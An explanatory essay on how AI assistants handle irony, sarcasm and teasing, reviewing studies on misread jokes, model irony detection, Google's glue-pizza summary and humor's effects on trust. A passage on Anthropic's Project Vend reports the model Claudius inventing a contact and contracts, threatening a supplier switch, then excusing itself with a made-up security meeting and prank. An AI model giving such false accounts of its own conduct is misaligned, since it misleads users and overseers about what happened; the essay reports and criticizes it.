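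Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested whether people interpret the same replies differently when they believe an AI wrote them. They showed 59 Mandarin speakers short written exchanges. In one, somebody says they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" About half the participants believed the replies came from a person, and the rest believed they came from an AI companion. Asked afterward about the 40 ironic replies, participants who believed a person wrote them called an average of 28 ironic and 6 a misunderstanding. For those who believed an AI wrote them, the averages were 22 and 16.

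Readers still credited the AI with irony more often than not. Rao and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found that a response that researchers associate with rejecting a literal reading was weaker for the AI's irony. They interpret this as readers attributing less intention to the AI. But the response was also weaker in people who considered AI trustworthy, which they interpret as less effort. Because a weaker response can be interpreted in both ways, the readers' own answers are clearer evidence.

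All of these readers already knew that fried chicken isn't healthy, so those who missed the irony thought less of the AI but didn't form a false belief about food. A reader who doesn't know the facts can't notice that the sentence contradicts them, and may believe it.

### Why writers think they are being clear

Human writers also overestimate how well their sarcasm comes across. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students sent a partner short statements, some sincere and some sarcastic, either by email or as voice recordings. With either medium, senders expected their partners to recognize the intended tone about 78 percent of the time. Partners who heard the recordings were right 73 percent of the time, but those who read the emails were right only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

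Kruger and colleagues favor egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective, as the explanation. Someone who means a line sarcastically hears the sarcasm while typing and forgets that the reader can't. In a later experiment, senders became less overconfident after reading their messages aloud in the wrong tone. In another, people who emailed jokes strongly overestimated how funny the recipients would find them. Developers who write sample jokes for an assistant are in the same position, because they already know which lines are jokes.

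Later research is divided. A 2016 study by Riordan and Trichtinger, cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, also found overconfidence about emotion in email. But Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *“I get u”. People correctly interpret the tone of text messages and emails*, argue that everyday misunderstanding is rarer than people assume. They asked senders and receivers of real messages to rate how positive each one was, from 1 to 9. For 171 texts between friends, senders intended an average of 7.39 and receivers perceived 7.25. For 61 work or school emails, the averages were 6.92 and 7.07.

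Those averages show that receivers don't systematically read messages as too negative, but receivers could still misread individual messages, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The correlation between senders' and receivers' ratings was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails, and for texts the gap between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The correlations may be low partly because nearly all the messages were positive, so the ratings had little room to vary. The study also didn't look at sarcasm specifically, and its participants were friends. An assistant that meets a user for the first time is closer to the situation in the 2005 experiments.

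### What a wink can do

Writers can mark a joke with an emoji. Garcia, Țurcan and colleagues, in *Emoji as a Tool to Aid the Comprehension of Written Sarcasm*, tested the winking face on 48 people aged 18 to 28 and 48 aged 65 to 81. The participants read short scenarios, such as one in which a woman texts a scruffy friend at a party, "I see you made an effort". They rated how the friend would interpret the message, from 1 (literally) to 8 (sarcastically). These are the averages for critical messages:

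| Message | Younger, no wink | Younger, wink | Older, no wink | Older, wink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 5.89 | 6.37 | 4.47 | 6.38 |
| Literal | 2.00 | 3.01 | 1.57 | 3.39 |
| Difference | 3.89 | 3.36 | 2.90 | 2.99 |

Older readers often missed the sarcasm when there was no wink, but with the wink they recognized it as well as younger readers did. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the wink helps older readers overcome their difficulty. But it also made literal messages seem more sarcastic, by nearly as much. As a result, the wink hardly improved older readers' ability to tell sarcastic messages from literal ones, and it slightly worsened younger readers' ability (last row). For messages of praise, it helped both groups a little.

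A winking emoji makes readers expect a joke whether or not there is one. It is informative only if the writer saves it for jokes, so an assistant that uses emoji in serious answers can no longer rely on it to signal a joke.

Emoji also mean different things to different readers. *The impact of emojis on verbal irony comprehension in computer-mediated communication* reports that a winking face helped American readers understand irony, while Chinese readers did better with a smiling one. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which a wink made sarcastic criticism seem harsher when the context was ambiguous. The word "kidding" is less elegant than an emoji but harder to misread.

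### Which readers are most at risk

*Irony Processing in Adults with ADHD* reviews earlier research and reports that irony is particularly difficult for young children and second-language users, depending on the children's maturity and the language users' proficiency. An assistant serves many people in both groups and often can't recognize them from a short message.

The evidence on autistic adults is mixed. In *Attenuated impression of irony*, Nuber, Jacob and colleagues (2018) found that autistic participants perceived irony less often than others did when a speaker's words clashed with their nonverbal signals. However, scores on a standard questionnaire of autistic traits didn't predict the result. In *Qualitative Differences in Attribution of Mental States to Other People*, participants had to explain why a character jokingly called a dog an elephant. About four out of five autistic participants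 gave answers such as that the dog was as big as an elephant. These answers leave out what the character was thinking, but they don't mean that the participants took the joke literally.

*Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* discusses two studies in which autistic participants correctly told ironic remarks from literal ones. It argues that the task was too easy to prove much, because participants had only two answers to choose from and the ironic remarks clashed with the context and had a distinctive intonation. Participants could therefore get the right answer by rejecting the literal reading, without working out what the speaker meant.

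That objection matters less for an assistant than for psychology. A user who sees that a remark can't be literal but misses its point is puzzled but doesn't hold a false belief. The bigger concern is that a text chat has no intonation to signal irony, and a plausible deadpan remark doesn't clash with the context either. The autistic adults in Zalla and colleagues' study could recognize irony but didn't use the speaker's occupation as a clue. So even if an assistant acquired a reputation for joking, that reputation might protect some users less than others.

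### Models as readers

An assistant also has to understand its users' irony, and other programs increasingly read what an assistant writes. A few years ago, models were poor at detecting irony. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2024 benchmark in which 11 large models were worse at detecting sarcasm than smaller systems trained for the task. GPT-4 did best of the 11.

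Current results on irony range from very good to very poor. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a speaker meant. The ironic remarks came from short scenarios written for testing and from two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Each question had four or five answers, so guessing would average at most 25 percent. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the models and for native speakers, who answered only the sitcom questions.

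| Reader | English scenarios | English sitcom | Chinese scenarios | Chinese sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 77 | 50 | 76 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 48 | 63 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51 | 35 | 43 | 42 |
| Native speakers | – | 85 | – | 90 |

Gemini's lead over people is small and is based on only 20 irony questions per sitcom set, answered by ten people. Cao and colleagues also changed the characters' names but kept the dialogue, which Gemini may have seen in training. On the other hand, they switched off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning and didn't test the strongest models of autumn 2026. The best assistants probably recognize most irony when they have the surrounding conversation, but smaller models clearly don't.

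When the models were wrong, they tended to be too literal. On the English sitcom questions about irony, 54 percent of their errors were literal readings, compared with 45 percent of people's. On the Chinese questions, the figures were 76 and 15 percent, although people made only about 20 errors. Across the whole benchmark, literal readings made up a slightly larger share of the models' errors when they were asked to reason step by step, and a smaller share when they were asked to consider what the speaker was thinking.

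*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) found an even wider range of accuracy on 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. On the hardest sarcastic posts, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time and Llama 3.2 3B only 4 percent of the time. With five categories to choose from, that is far worse than chance, presumably because Llama labeled mock praise as real praise. Gemini's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Haman kept only posts that three leading models had labeled unanimously, which removes the ambiguous sarcasm that causes trouble in practice. One of the three was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family.

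Explaining a theory of irony in the prompt can help weaker models recognize it. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested this with Grice's theory. Accuracy on irony rose from 55 to 73 percent in one small model, from 47 to 70 in another and from 40 to 55 in a third. But the same prompt made all three worse at recognizing deceit, by 2 to 11 points. Prompting a model to look harder for innocent hidden meanings may therefore make it easier to deceive.

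The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that larger models don't automatically understand sarcasm that depends on culture or context. It also reports that skill at detecting sarcasm transfers poorly from varieties such as British English to ones such as Indian English.

### How a joke became a recipe

The best-known case of software missing a joke came in May 2024, as Google was adding AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results. For cooks whose cheese wouldn't stay on a pizza, one summary recommended stirring about an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" into the sauce. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an apparent joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Google had recently agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for access to its content. According to the Daily Dot, Google said that such errors came from "extremely rare queries"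 and didn't represent most people's experience.

The Reddit user probably deceived no one at the time, because readers of the original post could see the forum, the other comments and the author's name. Google's summary, which was not meant as a joke, kept the quantity and the helpful tone but left out everything that marked the post as a joke. Willison (2024) called gullibility a fundamental trait of language models in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, but the scores above suggest that this claim is now too broad for the best models.

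A later error was more worrying. Google stopped showing AI Overviews for searches that had produced the glue advice, but 9to5Google reported that a developer then searched for how much glue to add to pizza and got an answer. This summary drew on news articles about the original mistake. The articles had quoted the advice to ridicule it, which is very close to what Sperber and Wilson mean by an echo, and the software again repeated the words without the attitude behind them.

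### Why the risk is higher for assistants

People often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer. They expect a sincere reply and don't know enough to notice when it is absurd. By contrast, someone who hears a friend make a deadpan claim about pizza has usually made pizza, so they can recognize the joke.

Users also paste replies into documents and post screenshots of them, usually of the one funny or surprising line. Willison had heard that developers talk about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose main danger is a screenshot that embarrasses the company. With a deadpan joke, the greater danger is that people who see the screenshot without the rest of the conversation will take the joke seriously.

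Finally, a model's real errors can look like deadpan. The glue recipe would have been a decent joke if the software had meant it as one. Suppose an assistant gives a deadpan false answer with probability *j* and makes an honest error with probability *e*. If a user notices that an answer is false and has no other clue, the chance that it is a joke is

P(joke) = *j* / (*j* + *e*)

Suppose a well-informed friend jokes in 5 percent of answers and errs in 1 percent. About 83 percent of the friend's false answers are then jokes. If an assistant jokes in 0.5 percent of answers and errs in 5 percent, only 9 percent of its false answers are jokes. These numbers are made up, but they show why it was reasonable for some readers to think the AI had misunderstood the fried chicken.

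If the assistant joked more often, users would recognize more of its jokes, but they would also start to laugh off real mistakes. If it joked in 5 percent of answers, for example, a false answer would be equally likely to be a joke or an error. Reducing errors and marking jokes both help without this side effect.

### One answer, three readers

Suppose a user has 41 drafts of a report in one folder and has been joking about them with the assistant for ten minutes. The user then asks how many drafts the company requires people to keep. The company has no such rule, but the assistant replies, deadpan, "Company policy requires you to keep 41."

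The user gets the joke. The earlier banter has made it clear that the two are being playful, and the number matches the folder, so the user can see that the assistant is echoing the user's own inability to delete anything. The only false belief the user might have is that the assistant has checked the policy.

The user then sends a colleague a screenshot of the question and the answer. The colleague doesn't know about the folder, so they don't see what 41 refers to, and the odd number makes the answer more convincing because few people would invent it. Companies do have strange rules, and an office assistant may well have access to them. The colleague might start saving drafts. A more skeptical colleague might decide that the assistant makes up policies and stop relying on it for questions it answers correctly.

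That night, another program goes through the team's chats and adds useful facts to a shared handbook. If it reads the whole conversation and runs on a strong model, it may well recognize the joke. But a company that processes thousands of chats has a reason to use a small, cheap model and give it only short extracts. Here the program misses the joke and adds "Draft retention: 41" to the handbook. A month later, a new employee asks the assistant the same question, and it seriously answers "41", citing the handbook.

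Adding "Kidding!" in the next message would help the user, who needs it least, but it wouldn't appear in the screenshot, and the program might store it separately or drop it. Putting the true answer in the same sentence as the joke is safer: "There's no rule, so keep the last two, though I see that you've been observing a stricter tradition." The colleague may not understand the part about tradition but will still get the right answer, and the handbook will contain it.

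## What are the risks when an assistant teases?

A user can recognize a tease as a joke and still be hurt by it. In a 2001 review of the research, the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues define a tease as an intentional provocation about something relevant to the target, with playful signs that soften it. They call these signs "off-record" because the speaker usually only hints at not being serious, such as by exaggerating, grinning or using a silly voice.

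In the reply "I give v7 until Thursday. Kidding, mostly," the provocation is the prediction that the user will soon need a v8. The oddly exact deadline and the word "kidding", an explicit substitute for a grin, soften the remark, which would otherwise just be criticism.

The same tease can come across as affection or as an attack, depending largely on the relationship. According to *Is teasing meant to be mean or nice* (2024), some researchers treat teasing as a form of bullying, while others see it as banter that can bring people closer. In 1998 Keltner and colleagues had fraternity members tease each other, and romantic couples do the same. Low-status members teased more gently than high-status ones, and satisfied couples more gently than dissatisfied ones. A powerful teaser can be harsher because the target may not dare to answer back. A close friend knows which subjects are sensitive,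 and the target has years of evidence that the friend means well.

### How teasers and targets rate the same tease

*Intentions in Teasing* (Kruger, Gordon and Kuban, 2006) reports five studies of whether teasers and targets see teasing differently. Kruger had also worked on the email experiments in which writers overestimated how well their sarcasm came across.

In the first study, one roommate in each of 35 pairs described a time they had teased the other. Both then privately rated how funny, light-hearted, mean, hurtful and annoying the tease was. In the second, 35 couples each rated four teases. In the third, 87 students recalled a tease involving a friend or relative, about half as the teaser and half as the target. In the fourth, 315 students wrote down a tease and 315 others, who were not the targets, read and rated it. Some readers also saw the teaser's explanation of their intent.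 The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 11, where higher is more favorable.

| Teasing between | Teaser's rating | Target's or reader's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Roommates | 7.77 | 6.82 |
| Couples, man teasing | 8.23 | 7.97 |
| Couples, woman teasing | 8.27 | 7.71 |
| Friends and family | 8.49 | 6.53 |
| Written tease, read by a stranger | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Written tease with the teaser's explanation | 7.52 | 6.79 |

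Teasers gave higher ratings than targets every time, though the gap was small among couples. The gap among friends and family may be inflated because those teasers and targets recalled different occasions. Explaining the intention reduced the gap for written teases from 1.00 to 0.73, a change at the edge of statistical significance.

Kruger and colleagues think the gap arises because targets see the teaser's good intentions less clearly and also give them less weight. In the study of friends and family, teasers rated the importance of having been "just kidding" at 9.31, and targets rated it at 6.31. The subject of the tease also seemed to matter, as teasers and targets differed by 3.19 points over teases about appearance but by only 0.69 over those about behavior. These figures come from groups of 5 to 12 people, so they are only suggestive.

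The fifth study comes closest to an assistant's situation, because near-strangers teased each other in writing. Students in groups of three spent up to ten minutes answering questions about things like their favorite movies and most embarrassing moments. One then wrote a teasing description of another, and the third was an observer. The experimenter told some teasers to give a playful ribbing and others to bring the person down a peg.

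On a scale from 0 to 5, the teasers rated the playful descriptions 2.56 and the targets rated them 2.45, not a significant difference. So teasers don't always see teasing more favorably than their targets do. But both ratings are only about the middle of the scale, which suggests that even well-meant teasing from a stranger isn't very enjoyable. Some teasers said they felt uncomfortable making fun of someone they barely knew, and Kruger and colleagues suspect that this lowered their ratings.

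The observers' ratings did not differ significantly from the targets', so outside raters who see only the text would probably give developers a better idea of how users will take a sample tease.

### Teasing a stranger in text

An assistant has little or no shared history with most of its users. Even if it remembers earlier conversations, it may know a user's spreadsheets well but nothing about their marriage. A friend who sees someone wince can apologize at once, but an assistant sees only what the user types next, and a hurt user may type "ok" or close the window.

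The assistant also doesn't know what state of mind the user is in. A file called "final-FINAL-v7" could be a wedding speech or the résumé of someone who lost their job that morning. A person who teases badly usually hurts one person, but if an assistant habitually teases a million users and hurts 1 percent of them, it hurts 10,000 people.

It isn't obvious whether the user or the assistant has more power in these conversations. The user can tell the assistant to stop, or leave. But people often come to an assistant because they don't know something, so a joke about their question comes from the side that knows more. When Hal, the sarcastic persona in Anthropic's sample prompt, greets a holiday plan with "Oh, Europe? How original!", the user has only asked for help. Teasing back doesn't restore the balance, because an assistant has no colleagues to be embarrassed in front of.

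A machine's unkind remarks can affect people even though they know it is a machine. In a 2019 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, Aaron Roth and colleagues had 40 people play a strategy game against a humanoid robot called Pepper, which praised some players and disparaged others. The disparaged players did worse. The robot's disparaging remarks were insults with little to soften them, so a friendly tease could have a much smaller effect or even the opposite one.

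### Invited and uninvited teasing

A user who asks for a roast has agreed to be mocked. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a short, balding computer science professor asks for one. The approved reply compares the professor's height to the growth of a slow-growing function and describes a hairline "receding faster than a calculus student's will to live during finals". Under the spec, refusing would be a violation. The reply mocks only the height, hair and occupation that the professor mentioned.

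OpenAI is much stricter about teasing that nobody asked for. If a user complains that a coworker types slowly, the assistant shouldn't answer, "Wow, what a genius!" The user might well laugh, but the rule against gratuitous abuse also protects people who aren't in the conversation.

Milder remarks can break OpenAI's rules too. The assistant shouldn't make unsolicited personal comments, and one rejected reply to a question about the weather calls the day "perfect for someone with your sense of style". An uninvited tease about someone's clothes would presumably be worse than that compliment. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to be condescending. When a user says that Massachusetts is their favorite state, a rejected reply puts "state" in quotation marks and points out that Massachusetts is a commonwealth. Old friends might take this as a tease, but it sounds like a correction when an assistant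 says it.

The rules on personal comments and condescension are only guidelines, so a user who has been joking about their own filenames has probably invited a light remark about them. An insult would still need an explicit request.

Even an explicit invitation to tease has limits. Someone who uploads a résumé and asks for a roast may not want jokes about a two-year gap, which could be due to illness. The assistant can stick to safer material, such as the claim to be "passionate about synergy", or ask whether anything is off limits. A request for a roast can also be a sign of distress, as in "Roast me, I deserve it." Users can't override OpenAI's rule against encouraging self-harm, so if other signs suggest the user is at risk, the assistant should drop the roast and offer support.

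Choosing a sarcastic personality is a broader invitation to tease. OpenAI released a weary, sarcastic voice called Monday on April 1, 2025, and that August it added a "Cynic" personality to ChatGPT, later renamed "Cynical". Someone who picks such a personality for fun may forget about it and later ask about a frightening test result. Ideally the assistant would then drop the sarcasm without being told.

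OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many users chose Monday or Cynical, or how many switched back, and user studies of teasing assistants from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. People do enjoy some teasing that they request. In August 2024, many gave ChatGPT screenshots of their Instagram pages, asked it to roast them and posted the results. But people post the roasts they like, so we can't tell from them how often a roast hurt someone. Google Assistant's users voted down "smell my feet", which they hadn't asked for.

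### "Just joking"

A tease can convey a judgment that the speaker later disowns. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp analyzed a similar move in her work on insinuation. A speaker who insinuates something conveys it without stating it, and is prepared to deny it if challenged. The speaker can insist on another possible meaning of the words, even unconvincingly, and the listener has trouble holding them to the real one.

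Suppose a user pastes the same broken formula for the third time and the assistant replies, "This formula and I are on first-name terms now." The user asks, "Are you saying I'm slow?" and the assistant answers, "Just joking!" The user can't tell whether the assistant implied they were slow and then took it back, or never implied it. They may still feel insulted, and they haven't learned what is wrong with the formula.

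An honest answer separates the joke from the serious part: "The first-name line was only a joke. The formula has been missing the same bracket each time, though, so let's fix that." The "mostly" in "Kidding, mostly" also shows that the remark was partly serious. In the full reply, the assistant then suggests using the date in the filename, so the user can act on the criticism.

Targets give less weight to "just kidding" than teasers do. In their fifth study, Kruger and colleagues asked both groups how far it made up for the negative things in the description, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Teasers averaged 5.51 and targets 4.00. The gap was widest for the hostile descriptions, at 5.85 against 3.10, so teasers excused themselves readily even when they had been trying to humble someone. However, the experimenter had told them to do this, so they had a better excuse than most teasers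 do.

Some institutions reject the excuse too. Google's harassment policy for YouTube makes an exception for insults in scripted satire, stand-up comedy and music, but the exception doesn't cover people who harass someone and then claim they were joking.

### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

An assistant can also use a joke to excuse an error. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the model Claudius.

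On March 31, according to The Decoder, Claudius imagined a business deal with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to switch suppliers. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, Claudius tried to send several emails to the company's security team.

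Claudius then worked out that it was April 1. According to Anthropic, Claudius's notes described a meeting with security at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation, though neither the meeting nor the joke had happened, and went back to running the shop.

Claudius said that it was the victim of a prank, which is slightly different from saying "I was joking", and it may not have meant to deceive anyone. Language models often fill gaps with plausible stories, and the date made a prank plausible. But the explanation did more damage to honesty than the claim about the blazer. Anyone can see that a program doesn't wear a tie, but a meeting with the security team is believable and hard for a customer to check. Claudius also put the blame on someone else, so an employee who accepted the story would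 have looked for a prankster instead of a fault in the system. The explanation didn't correct the earlier claims either, so a customer still wouldn't know whether there was a contract or who was bringing the order.

An excuse like this also makes users less likely to believe the assistant when it really was joking. Suppose an assistant makes a deadpan joke in 0.5 percent of its answers and an error in 5 percent, and users question all of these answers. If it says "just joking" about every joke and one error in five, the excused errors make up 1 percent of its answers, and only a third of its "just joking" replies are true.

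Under OpenAI's rule, an assistant that makes a significant error should try to acknowledge it immediately, then correct course or ask for guidance. Claudius could have followed this rule by saying something like "I can't deliver anything in person, and I was wrong to say I could. I also have no record of a signed contract." It could have joked about the tie after that.

### The case for teasing

Teasing can show that people are at ease with each other. In 1940 the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown described "joking relationships", in which custom allows or even requires certain relatives to tease each other and forbids them to take offense. Friends often have a looser version of this. People who are never teased may notice that others treat them as fragile or important, so teasing someone lightly can be a way to treat them as an equal.

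Teasing could also be a welcome change from flattery. An assistant that calls every plan brilliant gives the user no information, while one that says "Eleven meetings about having fewer meetings is certainly thorough" has at least pointed out a problem. But a tease can flatter too. The professor's roast compliments the professor by relying on jokes that only someone who knows theoretical computer science would get. An assistant trained on users' approval might learn to tease people mainly about things they are proud of, such as working too hard or owning too many books.

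An assistant also has a weaker claim to be the user's equal. Friends earn the right to tease by accepting teasing in return and by being around afterward if it goes wrong. An assistant can do some of this by making itself the first target and letting the user start the banter. If the user writes, "Yes, I know, v7, don't judge me," the assistant can reasonably answer, "No judgment. I've saved a space for v8."

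## Do people trust a funny assistant more, and should they?

Suppose an assistant and a user have been joking about a file called "final-FINAL-v7". The user then asks whether a contract renews automatically, and the assistant says it doesn't. The jokes could affect how the user takes that answer in several ways, and studies of humorous assistants don't all measure the same effect.

Liking is how much the user enjoys the assistant's company, and perceived competence is how capable the assistant seems. Felt trust is how much the user would say they trust it. Reliance is what the user does, such as filing a contract away without reading it. Warranted trust also depends on how accurate the assistant is.

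Questionnaires usually measure how much trust people feel. The questionnaire in *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of chatbot personalities, includes statements such as "The chatbot is dependable" and "I am wary of the chatbot". A user can agree that a chatbot is dependable without having checked any of its answers.

How much people trust an assistant and how well they judge its work can change separately. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated plans from a language model and from conventional planning software. The model's explanations made people more accurate at evaluating the plans but hardly changed their trust. Letting the model refine its plans showed some potential to raise trust, but didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. Whether the plans were correct had the most effect on both trust and accuracy, so people respond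 to quality when they can see it.

How much people like a chatbot and how much they trust it can also change independently. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people rated chatbots on likability, affective trust (roughly, emotional trust) and cognitive trust (roughly, trust in the chatbot's competence). Both kinds of trust fell when a chatbot made "personal relationship claims", presumably about having friends or family, but the reported results don't include a drop in likability. A chatbot that truthfully pointed out it was an AI lost likability and cognitive trust.

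Perceived competence seems to affect felt trust more than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a model's competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.31 points, while raising its warmth from lowest to highest increased trust by 0.60. Going from medium to high warmth made no clear difference. So if humor raises trust, it may do so mainly by making an assistant seem clever.

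### Early experiments

In the late 1990s, John Morkes, Hadyn Kernal and Clifford Nass tested how people respond to computers that joke. Participants worked on a task with a partner over a computer network. The partner's comments were preprogrammed, and only some participants received comments with jokes in them. *Effects of Humor in Task-Oriented Human-Computer Interaction and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Morkes, 2000) summarizes these experiments and two follow-ups.

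In the first experiment, participants thought their partner was a person. Those who were told jokes found the partner more likable and more cooperative, and they made more jokes themselves. The humor didn't affect how long or how hard they worked. In the second, participants knew the partner was a computer, and the jokes had broadly similar effects. But these participants were less sociable, showed less amusement and spent less time on the task than those in the first experiment.

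According to Morkes's summary, those last differences are between working with a computer and working with a person. Later authors have sometimes described them as effects of a computer's humor, but they are poor evidence that jokes reduce effort. The follow-ups added jokes that people found unfunny. When participants thought the partner was human, these jokes made their replies more unsociable but otherwise had little effect. The experiments measured liking, sociability and effort, and the summary includes no results on trust.

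In *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?* (Ceha, Lee and colleagues, 2021), participants spent about 40 minutes teaching a virtual student called Sigma to classify rocks. After each exchange, Sigma had an 80 percent chance of adding a remark. For 18 people, the remark was an affiliative joke, such as "What's a rock's worst enemy? Paper, haha!" For another 18, Sigma made fun of its own learning. For the remaining 17, it made a neutral comment, sometimes also with a "haha".

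People noticed the humor but didn't find the joking versions significantly more likable, or even funnier. Those who heard the affiliative jokes chose to teach longer, apparently by about eight minutes. But they compared two rocks less often than the neutral group did, and comparing took more thought than most of the other activities. Those who heard the self-mocking jokes were less likely to enjoy teaching, and they corrected and quizzed Sigma less often, but they explained things in their own words more often.

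Ceha and colleagues conclude that affiliative humor can increase motivation. But the motivation that rose was "external regulation", meaning doing something for payment or another outside reward. Quiz scores improved by about the same amount in all three groups. Six of the 18 people who heard the affiliative jokes wanted fewer of them.

The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. It measured liking, perceived intelligence and effort. The drop in checking is suggestive, since people who check less may catch fewer mistakes, but these participants were checking a student's knowledge, not deciding whether to follow its advice.

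### When a language model tells the jokes

*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment, which tested a chatbot that recommends films. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use affiliative humor, aggressive humor or self-defeating humor, or to be serious, and they gave a control version no instructions about personality. Each participant used only one version, in German. After the researchers excluded people who had finished too quickly or exchanged too few messages, 172 participants remained, with 31 to 39 in each group.

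Satisfaction averaged 3.68 for the control, 3.69 for the serious version and 3.51 for affiliative humor. Only the aggressive version clearly differed from the control, averaging 2.77, about 1.1 standard deviations lower. The aggressive chatbot also scored lower than the affiliative one on "social presence", or how much it seemed like a social partner (2.50 against 3.17). Enjoyment of the conversation didn't differ significantly among the five groups.

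Friendly jokes brought no measurable benefit over a plain chatbot in this experiment, though a small benefit is still possible. Given the group sizes and the spread of the scores, the true difference in satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 points lower for the affiliative version than for the control to 0.3 points higher. The friendly humor may also have been rather weak, since people rated that chatbot only 3.04 for affiliative humor and rated the self-defeating one 3.47 on the same scale.

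Dregger and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone relied on the recommendations. Such reliance would have been hard to judge anyway, because film recommendations are mostly a matter of taste.

People can even trust an AI less when it jokes. In a laboratory study and an online study published together in 2025, people evaluated AI that communicates science. Humor was associated with short-term declines in how trustworthy they found the AI, while they rated expressions of empathy as more trustworthy. Of the four groups the participants fell into, two hardly reacted to humor or empathy, and the other two were skeptical of humor. People seem to expect neutrality from a source that explains science, so the same jokes might reduce trust less in a chat about filenames.

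Shin, Bunosso and Levine, in *The influence of chatbot humour on consumer evaluations of services*, report three customer service experiments in which humor raised satisfaction with a chatbot but not with a human agent. They suggest that humor makes a chatbot seem less cold and machine-like, help that a human agent presumably doesn't need.

Humor is riskier after something has gone wrong. *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* (2025) describes two studies in which companies made fun of themselves after a service failure. The jokes could make customers uncomfortable and less willing to forgive the company or come back. Customers were more uncomfortable when the joke seemed less harmless, as benign violation theory would predict. The studies tested messages from companies rather than AI assistants, but an assistant that overwrites a report and then jokes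 about its clumsiness is in much the same position. The user may reasonably want it to restore the report before joking.

Ceha and colleagues cite a preliminary experiment in which a virtual tutor that used jokes and funny pictures improved learners' motivation and performance. They also cite a study in which a virtual agent's affiliative humor motivated people to behave more healthily. That is good if the agent's advice is sound, but such an agent could also motivate people to follow bad advice.

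### How a joke can change what people believe

A joke could make a claim more believable without adding any evidence, because people who are enjoying a message may be less inclined to argue with it. In 2007 Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne tested this with political comedy. In their first study, 212 students read one of four monologues by the comedian Bill Maher. In the second, 204 students read either a funnier or a less funny version of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy, with or without his name.

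In general, the students who found a message funnier liked its source more, read it more closely and argued with it less. But they also discounted it more, as something they needn't take seriously. These tendencies worked against each other, and at first the comic version was no more persuasive than the serious one. A week later its influence had grown, which is called a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember what a message claimed but forget why they discounted it. In the same way, someone who hears a joke about a company policy of keeping 41 drafts might later remember the number and forget that it was a joke.

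The sleeper effect doesn't seem to be general. Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies of humor and persuasion and found no support for it. They found that humor persuades only weakly. Its overall correlation with persuasion was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. The correlation was 0.12 for attitudes, 0.09 for intentions and 0.23 for knowledge.

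Persuasion rose with the intensity of the humor up to a point and then fell. Jokes related to the message worked better on people who cared about the subject. The analysis is too old to include assistants like ChatGPT. If its results carry over, a few relevant jokes might make an assistant slightly more persuasive and its answers, right or wrong, easier to remember.

Humor can also make true statements less believable. In *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures*, Bitterly and Schweitzer (2019) asked people to read about a job candidate who admits a weakness in an interview. In one experiment, with about 300 participants, the candidate admits to underseasoning food when cooking in a rush. In another, with 600, the candidate says, "I can't make Italian food." Some participants read only the admission, while others also read a serious remark after it ("I feel like an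 imposter") or a pun ("I feel like an imPASTA").

The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7. To measure belief, Bitterly and Schweitzer asked participants how well they thought the candidate could season food or cook Italian food, then reversed the scale.

| Admission | Rating | Alone | With a serious remark | With a pun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasoning | Warmth | 5.08 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| Seasoning | Competence | 4.91 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
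| Seasoning | Belief in the admission | 3.95 | 4.20 | 3.22 |
| Italian food | Warmth | 4.78 | 4.69 | 5.44 |
| Italian food | Competence | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Italian food | Belief in the admission | 5.59 | 5.69 | 4.68 |

The pun made the candidate seem warmer and more competent, but compared with the serious remark, it lowered belief in the admission by about 0.67 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. Bitterly and Schweitzer argue that listeners try to work out why someone is speaking. A joke suggests that the speaker wants to entertain rather than inform, so listeners also doubt the serious sentence next to it.

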